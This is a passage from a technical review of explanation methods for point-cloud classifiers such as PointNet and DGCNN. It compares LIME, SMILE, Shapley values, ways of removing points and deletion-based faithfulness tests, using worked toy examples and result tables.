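Suppose that every dropped point divides a cloud's weight by 99. The coefficients become roughly 0.15, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.02. C moves from third place to first, and the values are close to the effect of removing each point alone. The weighting in step 4 therefore determines what LIME measures. It measures a point's average effect in badly damaged clouds if the weights are flat, and the effect of losing the point from an almost intact cloud if they are steep.

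In practice, the choice of altered clouds limits what the weights can do. Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, keep each cluster with probability one half. With 128 clusters, nearly all the altered clouds have between 47 and 81 clusters left, so the regression has almost no nearly complete clouds to learn from, however steep the weights are. The "local" explanation therefore describes how the network treats objects with about half their surface missing.

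The linear model in Tan and Kotthaus's standard method had a weighted R² of 0.346, meaning that it accounted for about 35% of the weighted variation in the network's scores. That is low for a model meant to stand in for the network. Redundancy is one likely reason, since in a linear model a cluster adds the same amount whatever else is present. In the four-point example, the equal-weight fit predicts a score of 8.675 for the complete cloud, but the true score is 7.

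If a cluster contains some points that support the label and some that count against it, their contributions cancel out and the cluster looks unimportant. Tan and Kotthaus call this contribution neutralization. Smaller clusters help but need more samples. When Tan and Kotthaus made every point its own cluster, the map was no longer consistent with the other maps, which they attributed to having too few samples. They had 1,000 samples for 1,024 coefficients and an intercept, so the data could not have determined the coefficients even without noise.

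SMILE, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, changes step 4. As they describe it, LIME measures how far an altered cloud is from the original by cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two vectors. SMILE compares statistical distributions instead. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single coordinate is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. For one airplane classified by PointNet, the SMILE and LIME maps were identical, with the tail and wings scoring highest. The fit was also nearly the same, with an R² at 32 clusters of 0.529 for LIME and 0.539 for the best SMILE version, which uses the Anderson-Darling distance.

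That version had an unweighted error of 0.133, almost the same as LIME's 0.132. Its weighted error was far lower, about 0.000000001 against 0.109, but the weights must have been tiny, and multiplying an error by a tiny weight doesn't make the predictions any better.

### Removing recognisable parts

The number of clusters also changes the map. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, divided a chair by k-means and removed one cluster at a time. With 3 clusters, the top of the chair was the most important part. With 12, it was the front left corner of the seat and the lower part of a front leg. They conclude that clustering is unreliable here and instead use parts that people recognise, such as wings or wheels.

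Their method first classifies the object, then picks a segmentation network trained on that category to divide it into parts. It computes two scores for each part x, where P is the score of the predicted class and a is the original cloud:

$$S_{\text{absence}}(x)=|P(a)-P(a\text{ without }x)|,\qquad S_{\text{presence}}(x)=-|P(a)-P(\text{only }x)| .$$

The absence score is high if removing the part changes the network's output a lot. The presence score is always zero or below, and it is close to zero if the part alone produces nearly the same output as the full input. Because both scores use absolute values, neither shows whether a part supports the label or counts against it.

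Removing whole parts reveals some redundancy that removing single points misses. If A and B form one part in the four-point example and C and D form another, the parts' absence scores are 5 and 2. When A and B are removed separately, their absence scores are only 0.1 and 0.

But parts can also be redundant with each other. Among eight airplanes, Mulawade and colleagues found that the wings had the highest absence score on the four with two engines, while the fuselage had the highest on the four with four engines. They attribute this to the two engines on each side of a four-engine airplane, which still show where the wings were after the wings are removed. The network may well use wings in the same way on all eight. In that case, a low score for the wings means only that something else in the cloud can replace them.

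Using recognisable parts makes the division of an object more stable, but there can still be several sensible ways to divide it. On a motorbike, the two wheels together had a high score, but when Mulawade and colleagues separated them, the front wheel mattered more than the rear one. The segmentation networks were also only 65% to 80% accurate. The predicted class determines which segmentation network is used, so a misclassified object is divided into the parts of another class unless a person intervenes.

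### Shapley values

Removing one part from a complete object measures its effect in a single context. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all contexts. Imagine that the regions of a cloud arrive one after another in random order, and each gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n regions, it is

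$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where N is the set of all regions, S is a set of regions that have already arrived, and v(S) is the network's score when only those regions are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, applied this to several point-cloud networks. They divided each cloud into regions by choosing n well-spread points as centres and assigning every other point to the nearest centre. Their score v is the log-odds of the true label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that label. They represented an absent region by moving its points to the centre of the cloud. Computing the values exactly requires a score for every subset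 of regions, which is more than four billion scores for 32 regions, so they estimated the values by sampling.

In the four-point example, let the score of an empty cloud be 0. A adds 5 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 0.1 in the other half, so its value is the average, 2.55. B adds 4.9 if it comes before A and nothing otherwise, so its value is 2.45. The same calculation gives 1.1 for C and 0.9 for D. The four values add up to 7, and those of A and B add up to 5, which is how much the score drops when both points are removed.

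These numbers match those that LIME produced with equal weights because every redundancy in the example is between two points. If any one of three identical points is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but an equal-weight LIME coefficient of 1/4. The Shapley value gives every size of S the same total weight, so almost empty clouds count as much as half-full ones.

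KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values using LIME's procedure with a different weighting. Tan and Kotthaus found that it couldn't reliably distinguish helpful clusters from harmful ones on PointNet. They attribute this to the heavy weight it gives to samples that keep only one cluster and so lose the object's overall shape. A network's response to one isolated patch of a chair may have little to do with how it recognises chairs.

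### Six rankings of four points

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels won | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FBI | 6 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PointCloud Saliency Maps, α = 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss of score if removed alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Presence score | −2 | −2.1 | −5 | −5.2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
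| LIME, steep weights | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The table contains six different rankings, counting ties. FBI ranks B first, Shapley values rank it a close second, and single removal ranks it as irrelevant. None of these three results contains noise or approximation error, and the network is simple enough to check by hand. FBI correctly shows that B has the largest features, and single removal correctly shows that the network can do without B as long as A is there. Maps like these disagree because they measure different things, so comparing them can't show which one is wrong.

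For the same reason, agreement between maps is weak evidence that they are right. The gradient and integrated gradients both rank A first and give B a score of zero, but both miss points that lose narrowly. A caption that reads only "important points in red" doesn't give readers enough information to interpret the colours.

### Do the axioms settle it?

Defenders of Shapley values have a reply. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a score that satisfies four axioms:

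- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the full set minus the score of the empty set.
- **Symmetry:** players that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a player that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, so are the values.

If these are reasonable demands, the other scores in the table are at best approximations of the right one.

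The axioms do rule out some scoring methods. A fifth point with features (0, 1.5, 0) could never change the class score, but FBI would give it 1.5. The single-removal losses add up to 0.3 when there are 7 units to explain. Arguing from principles also makes some sense here. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated an attribution method's faults from the model's.

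However, the theorem applies only when there is a function v that scores every set of players, and a neural network doesn't come with one. Someone has to decide what the players are and what the network receives when some are absent. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reviewed the ways researchers had made the second decision and concluded that the results differ so much that they render "the uniqueness result meaningless".

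In the four-point example, an absent point has so far added nothing. Suppose instead that absent points move to the centre, and that a point at the centre has features (4, 0, 0.5). The empty cloud now scores 5, which leaves 2 units to divide, and the Shapley values become 0.55, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.4. C now ranks above A, although all four axioms still hold.

With a real network, the regions of an object could even count, taken together, against the correct class. Li and colleagues' PointNet classified a cloud collapsed to the origin as a guitar with 99.2% probability, which is 4.8 in log-odds. If it classified a real guitar correctly with 99% probability, or 4.6, then under Shen and colleagues' definition the scores of that guitar's regions would have to sum to −0.2.

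Other kinds of data have the same problem. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that on a set of credit records, replacing absent values with zero or the mean usually gave results that conflicted with those of all the other methods tried. Absent values can instead be filled in with values that usually occur alongside the present ones, but then an input the model doesn't use can get a high score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model for predicting mortality that did not use body mass index as an input. Body mass index still got a high Shapley value because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference.

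The choice of players matters just as much. Adding a second copy of B to the four points leaves the network's output at 7, since max-pooling ignores duplicates, but lowers A's Shapley value from 2.55 to 1.73. The two copies of B get 1.63 each, or 3.27 together, so B's location now outranks A. If both copies belong to one region, that region gets 2.45, B's original value, and A outranks it again. A part of the surface can therefore gain influence because the scanner sampled it more densely or because the clustering split it in two.

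Splitting one contributor into several can raise its total Shapley value. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study this problem in payments to people who supply training data. If two suppliers are both needed to create any value, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers under two names, and all three names are now needed, each name gets 1/3 and that supplier collects 2/3. By their general formula, a supplier who is one of 32 can almost double their share. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proves a similar result for groups of data, under a condition on how value grows with group size. Burnat and Davidson respond by merging near-duplicates into one unit before computing anything. This doesn't solve the problem for point clouds, because any two neighbouring points on a smooth surface are near-duplicates, so someone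 still has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

Different axioms also single out different methods. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that one version of the Shapley value, with a fixed reference input, is the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms. If one replaces a single item on that list, the only method left is integrated gradients. The item that leads to the Shapley value is demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature increases, then raising that feature must not lower its score. The item that leads to integrated gradients is proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. (The original 2017 argument for the uniqueness of integrated gradients had gaps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated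 Gradients Attribution Method*, point to published counterexamples and supply new sets of axioms that do work.)

The two lists lead to methods that disagree even on very simple functions, although both lists look reasonable. One such function returns the smaller of two numbers. With inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, which determines the result, while the Shapley value gives each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". The same disagreement appears in the table, where integrated gradients give 5 to A and 0 to B, while the Shapley values are nearly equal.

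Finally, efficiency is a sensible requirement only if the goal is to divide up the whole score. An engineer whose scanner occasionally misses a point may instead want to know which single point's loss would lower the score most. The answer is C, whose loss lowers it by 0.2. The Shapley value ranks A first and B second, even though losing B alone would not change the score.

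## What it means to remove a point

To test whether a classifier's decision depended on a point, a researcher has to construct the cloud without it, and there is more than one way to do that. The new cloud can have one point fewer, as it would if a scanner had missed the point, or something else can take the point's place. "The decision would change without this point" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies what, if anything, replaces the point.

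Images raise the same problem, since a black pixel is still input to the network. Tan and Kotthaus list three common ways to blank out part of an image: setting the pixels to zero, replacing them with an average, or reversing their signs. They object that the blanked area keeps an outline, which the network may still respond to. The problem is worse for point clouds because their numbers are coordinates. Setting a point's coordinates to zero moves it to the origin, on top of all the other removed points.

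### Deleting the points

Tan and Kotthaus therefore delete points outright. PointNet allows this because max-pooling works for any number of points. Tan (2025), in *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, calls the approach "baseline-free", meaning it needs no reference input.

Deleted points don't have to be replaced, but the network still receives a specific input, a cloud with a hole. The hole's outline and the parts around it may reveal what is missing, as the engines did for the wings of the four-engine airplanes. In networks that use neighbourhoods, deletion also affects the points that remain. In DGCNN, a point at the edge of the hole loses some of its nearest neighbours and gets more distant ones instead, so its features change even though it hasn't moved.

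Some networks can't process a cloud with too few points. According to Shen and colleagues, PointNet++ and PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to point clouds, need more than 512 points for the sampling step in their first layer, and DGCNN needs more than 20 for its neighbour search. Shapley values require a score for each region on its own, and when 1,024 points are split into 32 regions, each region has only 32 points on average. Shen and colleagues therefore moved absent points to the centre of the cloud, and did this for all their networks, including PointNet, to keep the comparison fair.

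### Moving the points to the centre

Zheng and colleagues proposed treating a point as removed when it is moved to the centre of the cloud. They argue that the outer points carry an object's shape. Once the clouds are aligned, the centre has the same coordinates in every cloud, so they expect points there to contribute almost nothing to recognition.

But a contribution that is the same for every cloud need not be zero. Let T be the set of points that stay and c the centre. In PointNet without alignment networks, moving the other points to c gives channel k the value

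$$\max\Big(\max_{x\in T}h_k(x),\;h_k(c)\Big),$$

whereas deleting them gives only the first of the two terms. The results agree in every channel exactly when c lies in the bounding set of T from PointNet's theorem. If T is most of an object, it probably has larger values than the centre in nearly every channel. If T is a small fragment, it may not.

In the earlier four-point example, deleting A and B lowered the score by 5, and deleting C and D lowered it by 2. If a point at the centre again has features (4, 0, 0.5), moving either pair there instead of deleting it lowers the score by only 1, so the two pairs tie.

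Zheng and colleagues checked whether moving points to the centre of a cloud approximates deleting them. They made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of the 1,024 points in one cloud and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. They chose the points at random, by furthest-point selection or by their own scores. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

That is good evidence for small removals on PointNet, at least where the scores chose the points. The random choices make an easier test, since PointNet keeps 87.7% accuracy even after losing 200 random points. All the clouds kept 924 points in place, which is the favourable case in the formula. Shapley values depend just as much on clouds where nearly every point has moved to the centre, and the check doesn't cover those.

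### An empty cloud that looks like a guitar

When every point has been moved to the same position, the cloud should count as empty, and a neutral network with 40 classes would give each class a probability of 2.5%. But the PointNet that Li and colleagues examined gives "guitar" a probability of 99.2%. They attribute this to the network's inductive bias (the assumptions built into its design) and conclude that even a cloud collapsed to one position carries information about shape.

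The formula for plain PointNet makes such a result less surprising. It takes the maximum of each feature over all points, so 1,024 identical points at the origin give the classifying layers the same input as a single point there. No object in the training data looks like that, but these layers have to return some label. Moving part of a chair to the centre may therefore both remove evidence for "chair" and add evidence for "guitar".

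Shen and colleagues found a similar case in a version of DGCNN that doesn't search for new neighbours at each layer. They had trained it on ten categories of object, using rotations and shifts chosen to cause errors. It classified the empty input as a knife with high confidence, almost the same as for a complete knife. They then trained the network five times from different starting parameters, and it classified the empty input as a knife every time. They don't explain why, but perhaps a thin object is the closest match for a cloud with no width.

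This bias affected one of Shen and colleagues' main results. To measure how smooth a network's influence maps are, they averaged the differences between the Shapley values of neighbouring regions and divided them by the difference between the scores of the complete and the empty cloud. For knives, that divisor is close to zero, which inflates the result. Under rotation, the specially trained network got a roughness of 0.054 with knives included and 0.022 without them, while the ordinary version got 0.050 and 0.049. So the special training appears to make the maps slightly rougher if knives are included, but less than half as rough if they are left out. Shen and colleagues report both sets of figures and base their conclusion on the one without knives.

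### Why the corners light up

A score based on moving points towards the centre can't measure a network's reliance on a point that is already there, because moving it by zero distance changes nothing. Integrated gradients has the same problem with images. Tan notes that the method tends to overlook pixels that resemble the reference input, even when they lie inside the object.

The exponent in Zheng and colleagues' scores also favours outer points. Both effects come from an object's geometry and would be present in any network, which may be why the maps highlighted corners whatever the network's design. Li and colleagues blame the choice of the centre as the reference.

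Corners might really matter to all these networks. Shen and colleagues found that the regions most sensitive to rotation usually lay on edges and corners and tended to have large Shapley values. But their finding is not independent evidence that corners matter, because they too moved absent regions to the centre, so a region that started near it had little chance of a large value.

### Moving the points onto the rest of the object

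Mulawade and colleagues move the unwanted points onto a randomly chosen point of the part that stays. They rejected moving them to the centre because a pile of points there can act as an extra feature. If the seat and backrest of a chair move to the centre, they form a dense clump where the remaining structure has no points. The centre of the remaining structure has the same problem, since the middle of four chair legs is empty.

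To test this, they moved an airplane's wings to a point on the tail and then to one on the fuselage. All 16 of the network's outputs were the same in both cases. They saw the same pattern with other points and took it as support for the method. In a network based on PointNet, however, the result follows from max-pooling, because a copy of a point that is already present can't raise any maximum. On such a network, the method is equivalent to deleting the points, with the practical advantage that the number of points stays the same.

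The equivalence doesn't hold for DGCNN. If several hundred points share one position, all 20 of each point's nearest neighbours can be at that same position. The same can happen to original points close by, which then lose their description of the local surface. In versions that also average over all points, the stacked points affect the average in proportion to their number. The choice of position could therefore matter a good deal. Mulawade and colleagues describe their method as suitable for any architecture, but they tested it on PointNet.

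Their account of the presence score, which keeps a single part, is also inconsistent. They say in one place that the other points move to the centre, and in another that they move to the chosen point. The difference is likely to be largest for this score because so little of the object is left.

### Smoothing and filling in

Chen and colleagues observe that a moved point is still part of the cloud and still contributes to its shape, so they remove the shape's features instead of its points. Their algorithm fits a plane to each point's neighbours and moves the point 70% of the way towards it. It then fits a new plane and moves the point away from it, which keeps the cloud from shrinking. After 80 rounds, the spread of curvature across the surface has halved, and the ratio of the cloud's shorter to its longer side has risen from 0.83 to 0.95, so the result is close to a sphere.

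Smoothing leaves no hole and no pile of points, but it measures something different. On a tent, it singled out the flat ground as the most important feature, while the scores of Zheng and colleagues singled out points along the skeleton. Each method did better in a deletion test that used its own kind of removal. A sphere also still carries information, since a network with a class for balls could reasonably classify it as one. Chen and colleagues themselves hope for better definitions of a "non-informative" cloud.

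A newer approach, *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026), fills the gaps left by removed regions with random patches of realistic surface. It looks for a small set of regions that preserves the label in at least a chosen share of trials when all the others are replaced. The patches are realistic because the test might otherwise measure the network's response to artefacts.

A cloud made of realistic patches isn't necessarily a realistic object, and added points can disturb the original ones. *What Remains and What Is Missing?* (2026), which studies semantic features rather than classification, measures how much generated points damage the features of observed points around them. Xing and Lagniez's guarantee holds for one cloud, one division into regions, one way of replacing them and one threshold, and they claim no causal necessity beyond those conditions.

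### The off-distribution objection

The remaining objection applies to some degree to every stand-in. For a cloud with a hole, it runs as follows:

1. The cloud is unlike the network's training data.
2. On unfamiliar input, the output may reflect the strangeness of the cloud and not the loss of evidence.
3. A drop in confidence is therefore ambiguous. It doesn't establish that the missing points were evidence for the label.

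The first premise is plausible for a network trained on the complete shapes of ModelNet40 and a hole the size of a chair's backrest. It is much weaker when only a few scattered points are removed, or when the network was trained on real scans, which already have holes.

The guitar and the knife support the second premise, since both networks were highly confident about inputs that contained no object. But these are extreme cases, and they don't show how much the strangeness of an input matters when a tenth of the points are missing.

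Suppose that removing a chair's backrest lowers the probability of "chair" by 0.3, and that cutting a round hole in a tabletop lowers the probability of "table" by the same amount. Lost evidence could explain the first drop, because a chair without a back resembles a stool. The second is harder to explain that way, because the legs and the outline of the top are still there. We can't tell from the size of a drop alone whether the classifier lost evidence it relied on or reacted to a shape unlike real data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own evaluation, removing points in certain places may lower accuracy because the cloud no longer resembles real data.

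Even if the objection is right, a network that changes its label when a particular hole appears does depend on that hole not being there, for whatever reason. Someone whose scanner produces such holes may not need to know more. It is harder to show that the original decision relied on the missing points.

### How far the replies go

One reply is to train the network on partial clouds, so that holes are no longer unusual inputs. This works well if the network in use was trained that way from the start and the holes resemble those in its training data. Training with random points missing, as in one version of PointNet++, prepares a network for sparse clouds but not necessarily for large gaps. If the network has only processed complete shapes, someone has to retrain it, and Tan objects that the test is then no longer of the original model. A retrained network can also learn to use the remaining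 points, so its accuracy may stay high even if the original relied heavily on the removed ones.

Another reply is to find a reference input that really is uninformative. Tan proposes the input that leaves the network most uncertain:

$$x'=\arg\max_x\Big(-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x)\Big),$$

where p_c(x) is the probability the network gives class c. The quantity in brackets is the entropy. With 40 classes it can reach 3.69, when all of them are equally likely. For the cloud that PointNet labels a guitar, it is at most 0.08.

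Tan first tried this on small artificial tables, where the columns that determined the label were known. Integrated gradients came closest to the right answer when the entropy of the reference was near its maximum. On images, the new reference did about as well as the best alternatives, or better. However, Tan's image test blanks out pixels with the same maximum-entropy input, which may favour the method, much as Chen and colleagues' way of removing points favoured theirs.

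Tan didn't test this reference on point clouds, where it would be harder to apply. Each pixel of an image has a counterpart in the reference image, but the points of a cloud have no fixed order, so it is unclear which reference point should replace which. High entropy can also result from strong evidence for many classes at once, as well as from a lack of evidence. And starting from a neutral reference doesn't make the partly altered clouds between it and the original any more like the classifier's training data. Tan acknowledges a similar problem in images, where changing one pixel still breaks its correlation with its neighbours.

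The third reply is to compare deleting the points a map scores highest with deleting random points. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the 200 highest-scoring points, PointNet's accuracy fell to 44.3%. That is about half its accuracy after losing 200 random points, and the number of missing points can't explain the difference.

Deleting the points a map ranks highest might do more harm than random deletion partly because of the shape of the damage. Random deletion thins a cloud evenly, whereas Zheng and colleagues report that the points their method drops always form clusters. Holes do more harm than thinning even when they are made without a map. On ModelNet-C, PointNet lost more accuracy from deleted clusters than from random deletion, although the clusters contained fewer points. A map that picked out arbitrary clusters could therefore beat random removal without containing any information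 about the network. Random clusters of the same size would be a fairer comparison, but they would still not control for position, because a hole at the edge of an object changes its outline and one in the middle of a flat surface doesn't.

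## Deletion tests and other checks of faithfulness

The comparison with random deletion belongs to a family of tests for influence maps. If a map is faithful, deleting its highest-scoring points should harm the classifier's decision more than deleting other points. Researchers have measured this effect and used the results to rank methods. The rankings depend on details of the tests, and a map can do well for reasons that have little to do with what the classifier used.

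### Necessity and sufficiency

Let S_i be the highest-scoring points of a cloud x_i, for example the top fifth. These points are necessary if the network changes its label when it loses them, and sufficient if it keeps its label when it has nothing else. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) describes two measures, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, that count label changes over N inputs. For point clouds they become

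$$\text{Fid}^{+}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y(x_i\setminus S_i)=\hat y(x_i)\big],\qquad \text{Fid}^{-}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y(S_i)=\hat y(x_i)\big],$$

where ŷ is the label the network gives, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity+ is the share of clouds whose label changes without the top points, so it should be high. Fidelity− is the share whose label changes when only the top points stay, so it should be low. (The original formulas remove a feature by multiplying it by zero, which would send a point to the origin. The version above deletes it.)

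Point-cloud studies usually report accuracy instead. Fidelity+ is then the accuracy lost when the top points are deleted, and Fidelity− is the accuracy lost when only those points are kept. The two versions can differ when the network makes mistakes. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 clouds correctly, and deleting the top points makes 40 of the correct labels wrong, corrects 5 of the wrong ones, and changes 2 wrong labels to other wrong labels. Accuracy falls by 35 percentage points, although 47 labels have changed. In the 5 corrected clouds, the map may have highlighted exactly the points that caused the error, but these corrections lower its accuracy-based Fidelity+ score.

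A set of points can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity. The toy cup keeps its label when the handle point A is the only point left, so A is sufficient. It also keeps its label when only A is deleted, because B replaces it, so A is not necessary. The pair A and B is sufficient and also necessary, because the label changes to "bowl" when both are deleted. Near-duplicate points probably make sufficiency without necessity common in point clouds, because small sufficient sets are easy to find but a necessary set has to include all the near-duplicates that can replace each other.

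A low Fidelity− doesn't mean that a map is complete, either. A map that highlighted only A would get a perfect score on the toy cup and still miss B. Tan objects that deletion tests check whether the highlighted features matter but can't detect influential features that the map has left out. Tan uses "sufficiency" to mean that a map includes every feature with a major influence, which is a stronger requirement than a low Fidelity−.

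### Deleting 10% to 90% of the points

A deletion curve repeats the necessity test with deletions of several sizes. Levi and Gilboa used one to test FBI on all 2,468 test shapes of ModelNet40. They removed between 10% and 90% of each cloud, most influential points first, and summarised the results by the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster. Besides PointNet and DGCNN, they used GDANet, which separates the contours of a shape from its flat areas, and RPC, which combines the most robust components of other networks.

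| Order of deletion | PointNet | RPC | GDANet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.65 | 66.12 | 59.43 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 61.93 | 57.85 | 51.66 |
| LIME, 1,024 clusters | 63.67 | 62.22 | 56.02 | 52.97 |
| Gradients | 61.95 | 59.71 | 54.43 | 50.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.51 | 56.63 | 48.65 | 41.38 |
| LIME, 128 clusters | 50.68 | 47.22 | 43.52 | 34.80 |
| FBI | 39.20 | 43.57 | 40.00 | 41.05 |

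FBI has the smallest area on three networks, and LIME has the smallest on DGCNN. Because the networks tolerate random deletion to different degrees, each method's gap to random deletion is more informative than the area itself. FBI's gap is 29.45 on PointNet, 22.55 on RPC, 19.43 on GDANet and 14.55 on DGCNN, while the gap for LIME with 128 clusters stays between 15.91 and 20.80. This fits how the methods work, since FBI depends on features that mostly describe one location in PointNet but a whole neighbourhood in DGCNN, whereas LIME uses only inputs and outputs.

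Levi and Gilboa combined each point's features into one score with a plain sum for simplicity, but they found that norms that give more weight to large features worked better on DGCNN and GDANet. The table therefore somewhat understates how well feature size can do on those two networks.

For the two LIME rows, the running time was about 50 seconds per cloud with 128 clusters and less than one second with 1,024, so the 1,024-cluster version probably made far fewer queries. Its poor result may be due to the smaller number of queries as much as to the larger number of clusters.

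Deleting critical points first does barely better than random deletion here, but the test is poorly suited to a score with only two values. Levi and Gilboa explain that once all the critical points have been deleted, the remaining points are deleted in random order. If a network has fewer than about 100 critical points, they are all gone within the first 10% of the cloud, and the rest of the curve gives almost no information about the map.

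Zheng and colleagues found a much larger effect from deleting critical points than the previous study, in which critical points looked only slightly better than chance. They tried several deletion strategies based on critical points and reported the most effective one. After it had removed 200 of 1,024 points, PointNet's accuracy was 58.1%, about 30 percentage points lower than after random deletion (87.7%). Deletion based on their own saliency scores lowered accuracy further, to 44.3%. On handwritten digits turned into point clouds, accuracy was 80.0% with critical points, 94.8% with random deletion and 49.2% with saliency scores.

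### Deleting half of DGCNN's points

Li and colleagues deleted the 500 highest-scoring of 1,024 points and measured DGCNN's remaining accuracy. The table lists their results from the smallest drop in accuracy to the largest, with the time needed to explain one cloud.

| Method | Accuracy left | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| PointCloud Saliency Maps, one pass | 89.87% | 0.05 |
| PointCloud Saliency Maps, 20 steps | 79.86% | 0.85 |
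| Critical Points++ | 75.08% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, one pass | 73.50% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 10 steps | 69.08% | 0.17 |
| LIME, 100 queries | 67.99% | 0.54 |
| InfoCons, 20 steps | 63.70% | 0.29 |
| LIME, 1,000 queries | 45.22% | 4.54 |

"Critical Points++" here means the average of a point's features, which is close to FBI. LIME beats it, and LIME also beat FBI on DGCNN in Levi and Gilboa's test, so two groups with different protocols agree on this comparison.

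The most surprising figure is DGCNN's 89.87% accuracy after losing the half of each cloud that one-pass saliency ranked as most important. Its accuracy on intact ModelNet40 shapes is about 92%, so the deletion hardly affected it. The table has no row for random deletion, so it is hard to tell whether the map did any better than chance.

Both studies treat a larger drop in performance as a sign of a better explanation, and Li and colleagues call the procedure a "point-drop attack". They caution that a large drop may only show that the cloud no longer resembles real data, and this caveat applies to every figure in the table. LIME's lead of more than 18 percentage points could mean that it finds the evidence DGCNN uses, or that deleting the points it selects leaves holes DGCNN can't handle.

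### Why the rankings change

Recomputing the scores during deletion lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for both saliency maps and InfoCons. Without recomputing, saliency maps come last by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues recompute after every five points, so each new map can pick up near-duplicates of the points already deleted. Li and colleagues deleted ten points per step. Twenty such steps account for only 200 of the 500 points, so the remaining 300 were presumably deleted in the order of the last map.

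Recomputing the map after each step is reasonable if the aim is to find the most damaging set of points. But a person who wants to understand a decision usually looks at one map of the intact cloud. The one-pass figure tests that map, while the 20-step figure tests a sequence of maps, most of which describe clouds that have already lost points. A method can therefore score well on the 20-step test even if its map of the intact cloud is nearly useless.

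The number of deleted points also affects how the methods compare. Li and colleagues warn that InfoCons may not beat saliency maps when only a few points are deleted, but they found that one-pass InfoCons did better when they deleted more. They attribute this to how it handles redundancy. A gradient is most accurate for small changes, so it makes sense that a gradient-based ranking would start well and then fall behind. The methods in the table might have ranked differently if the cut-off had been 100 points instead of 500.

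Li and colleagues attribute the early advantage of saliency maps to their access to the true label. The test measures accuracy, which is how often the network predicts that label. A method that explains the predicted class does not use the true label, so on a misclassified cloud it marks the evidence for the wrong label. Deleting that evidence can only leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. Counting changes in the predicted label, as Fidelity+ does, would remove this disadvantage.

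LIME may have an advantage of its own, because it learns from altered clouds that are missing about as much of their surface as the test removes. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat the general criticism that every deletion measure needs some way of removing features and favours methods that use the same one internally. A fairer comparison would use several kinds of removal and check whether the methods' ranking stays the same.

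### Helpful and harmful points

Deletion can also test the sign of a score. Removing a point that counts against the label should help the network, and Zheng and colleagues found that dropping points with negative scores did improve recognition. Tan and Kotthaus built a test on this idea. For 1,000 ModelNet40 shapes, they removed points with positive scores, points with negative scores, and random points, and recorded how PointNet's score for the predicted class changed each time. After subtracting the random curve from the other two, they computed

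$$\bar p=-\,\text{average of }\rho\,(S_{\text{pos}}-S_{\text{rdm}},\;S_{\text{neg}}-S_{\text{rdm}}),$$

where ρ is the correlation coefficient. A result of 1 means that helpful and harmful points have exactly opposite effects, as they should. Tan and Kotthaus call the result plausibility, but since it compares a map with the network and not with human expectations, it is really a measure of faithfulness.

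With up to 15% of the points removed, LIME scored 0.622, integrated gradients 0.484, KernelSHAP −0.205 and plain gradients −0.574. Removing up to half lowered LIME to 0.372 and integrated gradients to 0.236, but both remained ahead of the others.

The negative result for plain gradients is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Tan and Kotthaus add up a point's scores for its three coordinates. But a gradient's sign shows only which way a coordinate would have to move to raise the class score, so a positive sum doesn't mean that the point supports the label, and rotating the object can reverse the sign. Integrated gradients multiply each gradient by the coordinate's difference from the reference input, which makes the sign meaningful. The test also ignores the size of the effects. A method could get a perfect result even if deleting its "helpful" points lowered the score by only a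 hundredth and deleting its "harmful" points raised it by only a hundredth, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

### Keeping only the top regions

Tests of sufficiency are rarer. Xing and Lagniez built their method, MiSS, around one. They divide each ModelNet40 shape into 16 regions, keep at most six, and repeatedly replace the rest with patches from other shapes. The precision of the kept set is the share of these replacements after which the network still gives its original label. Fidelity−, computed with the same replacements, would equal one minus the average precision.

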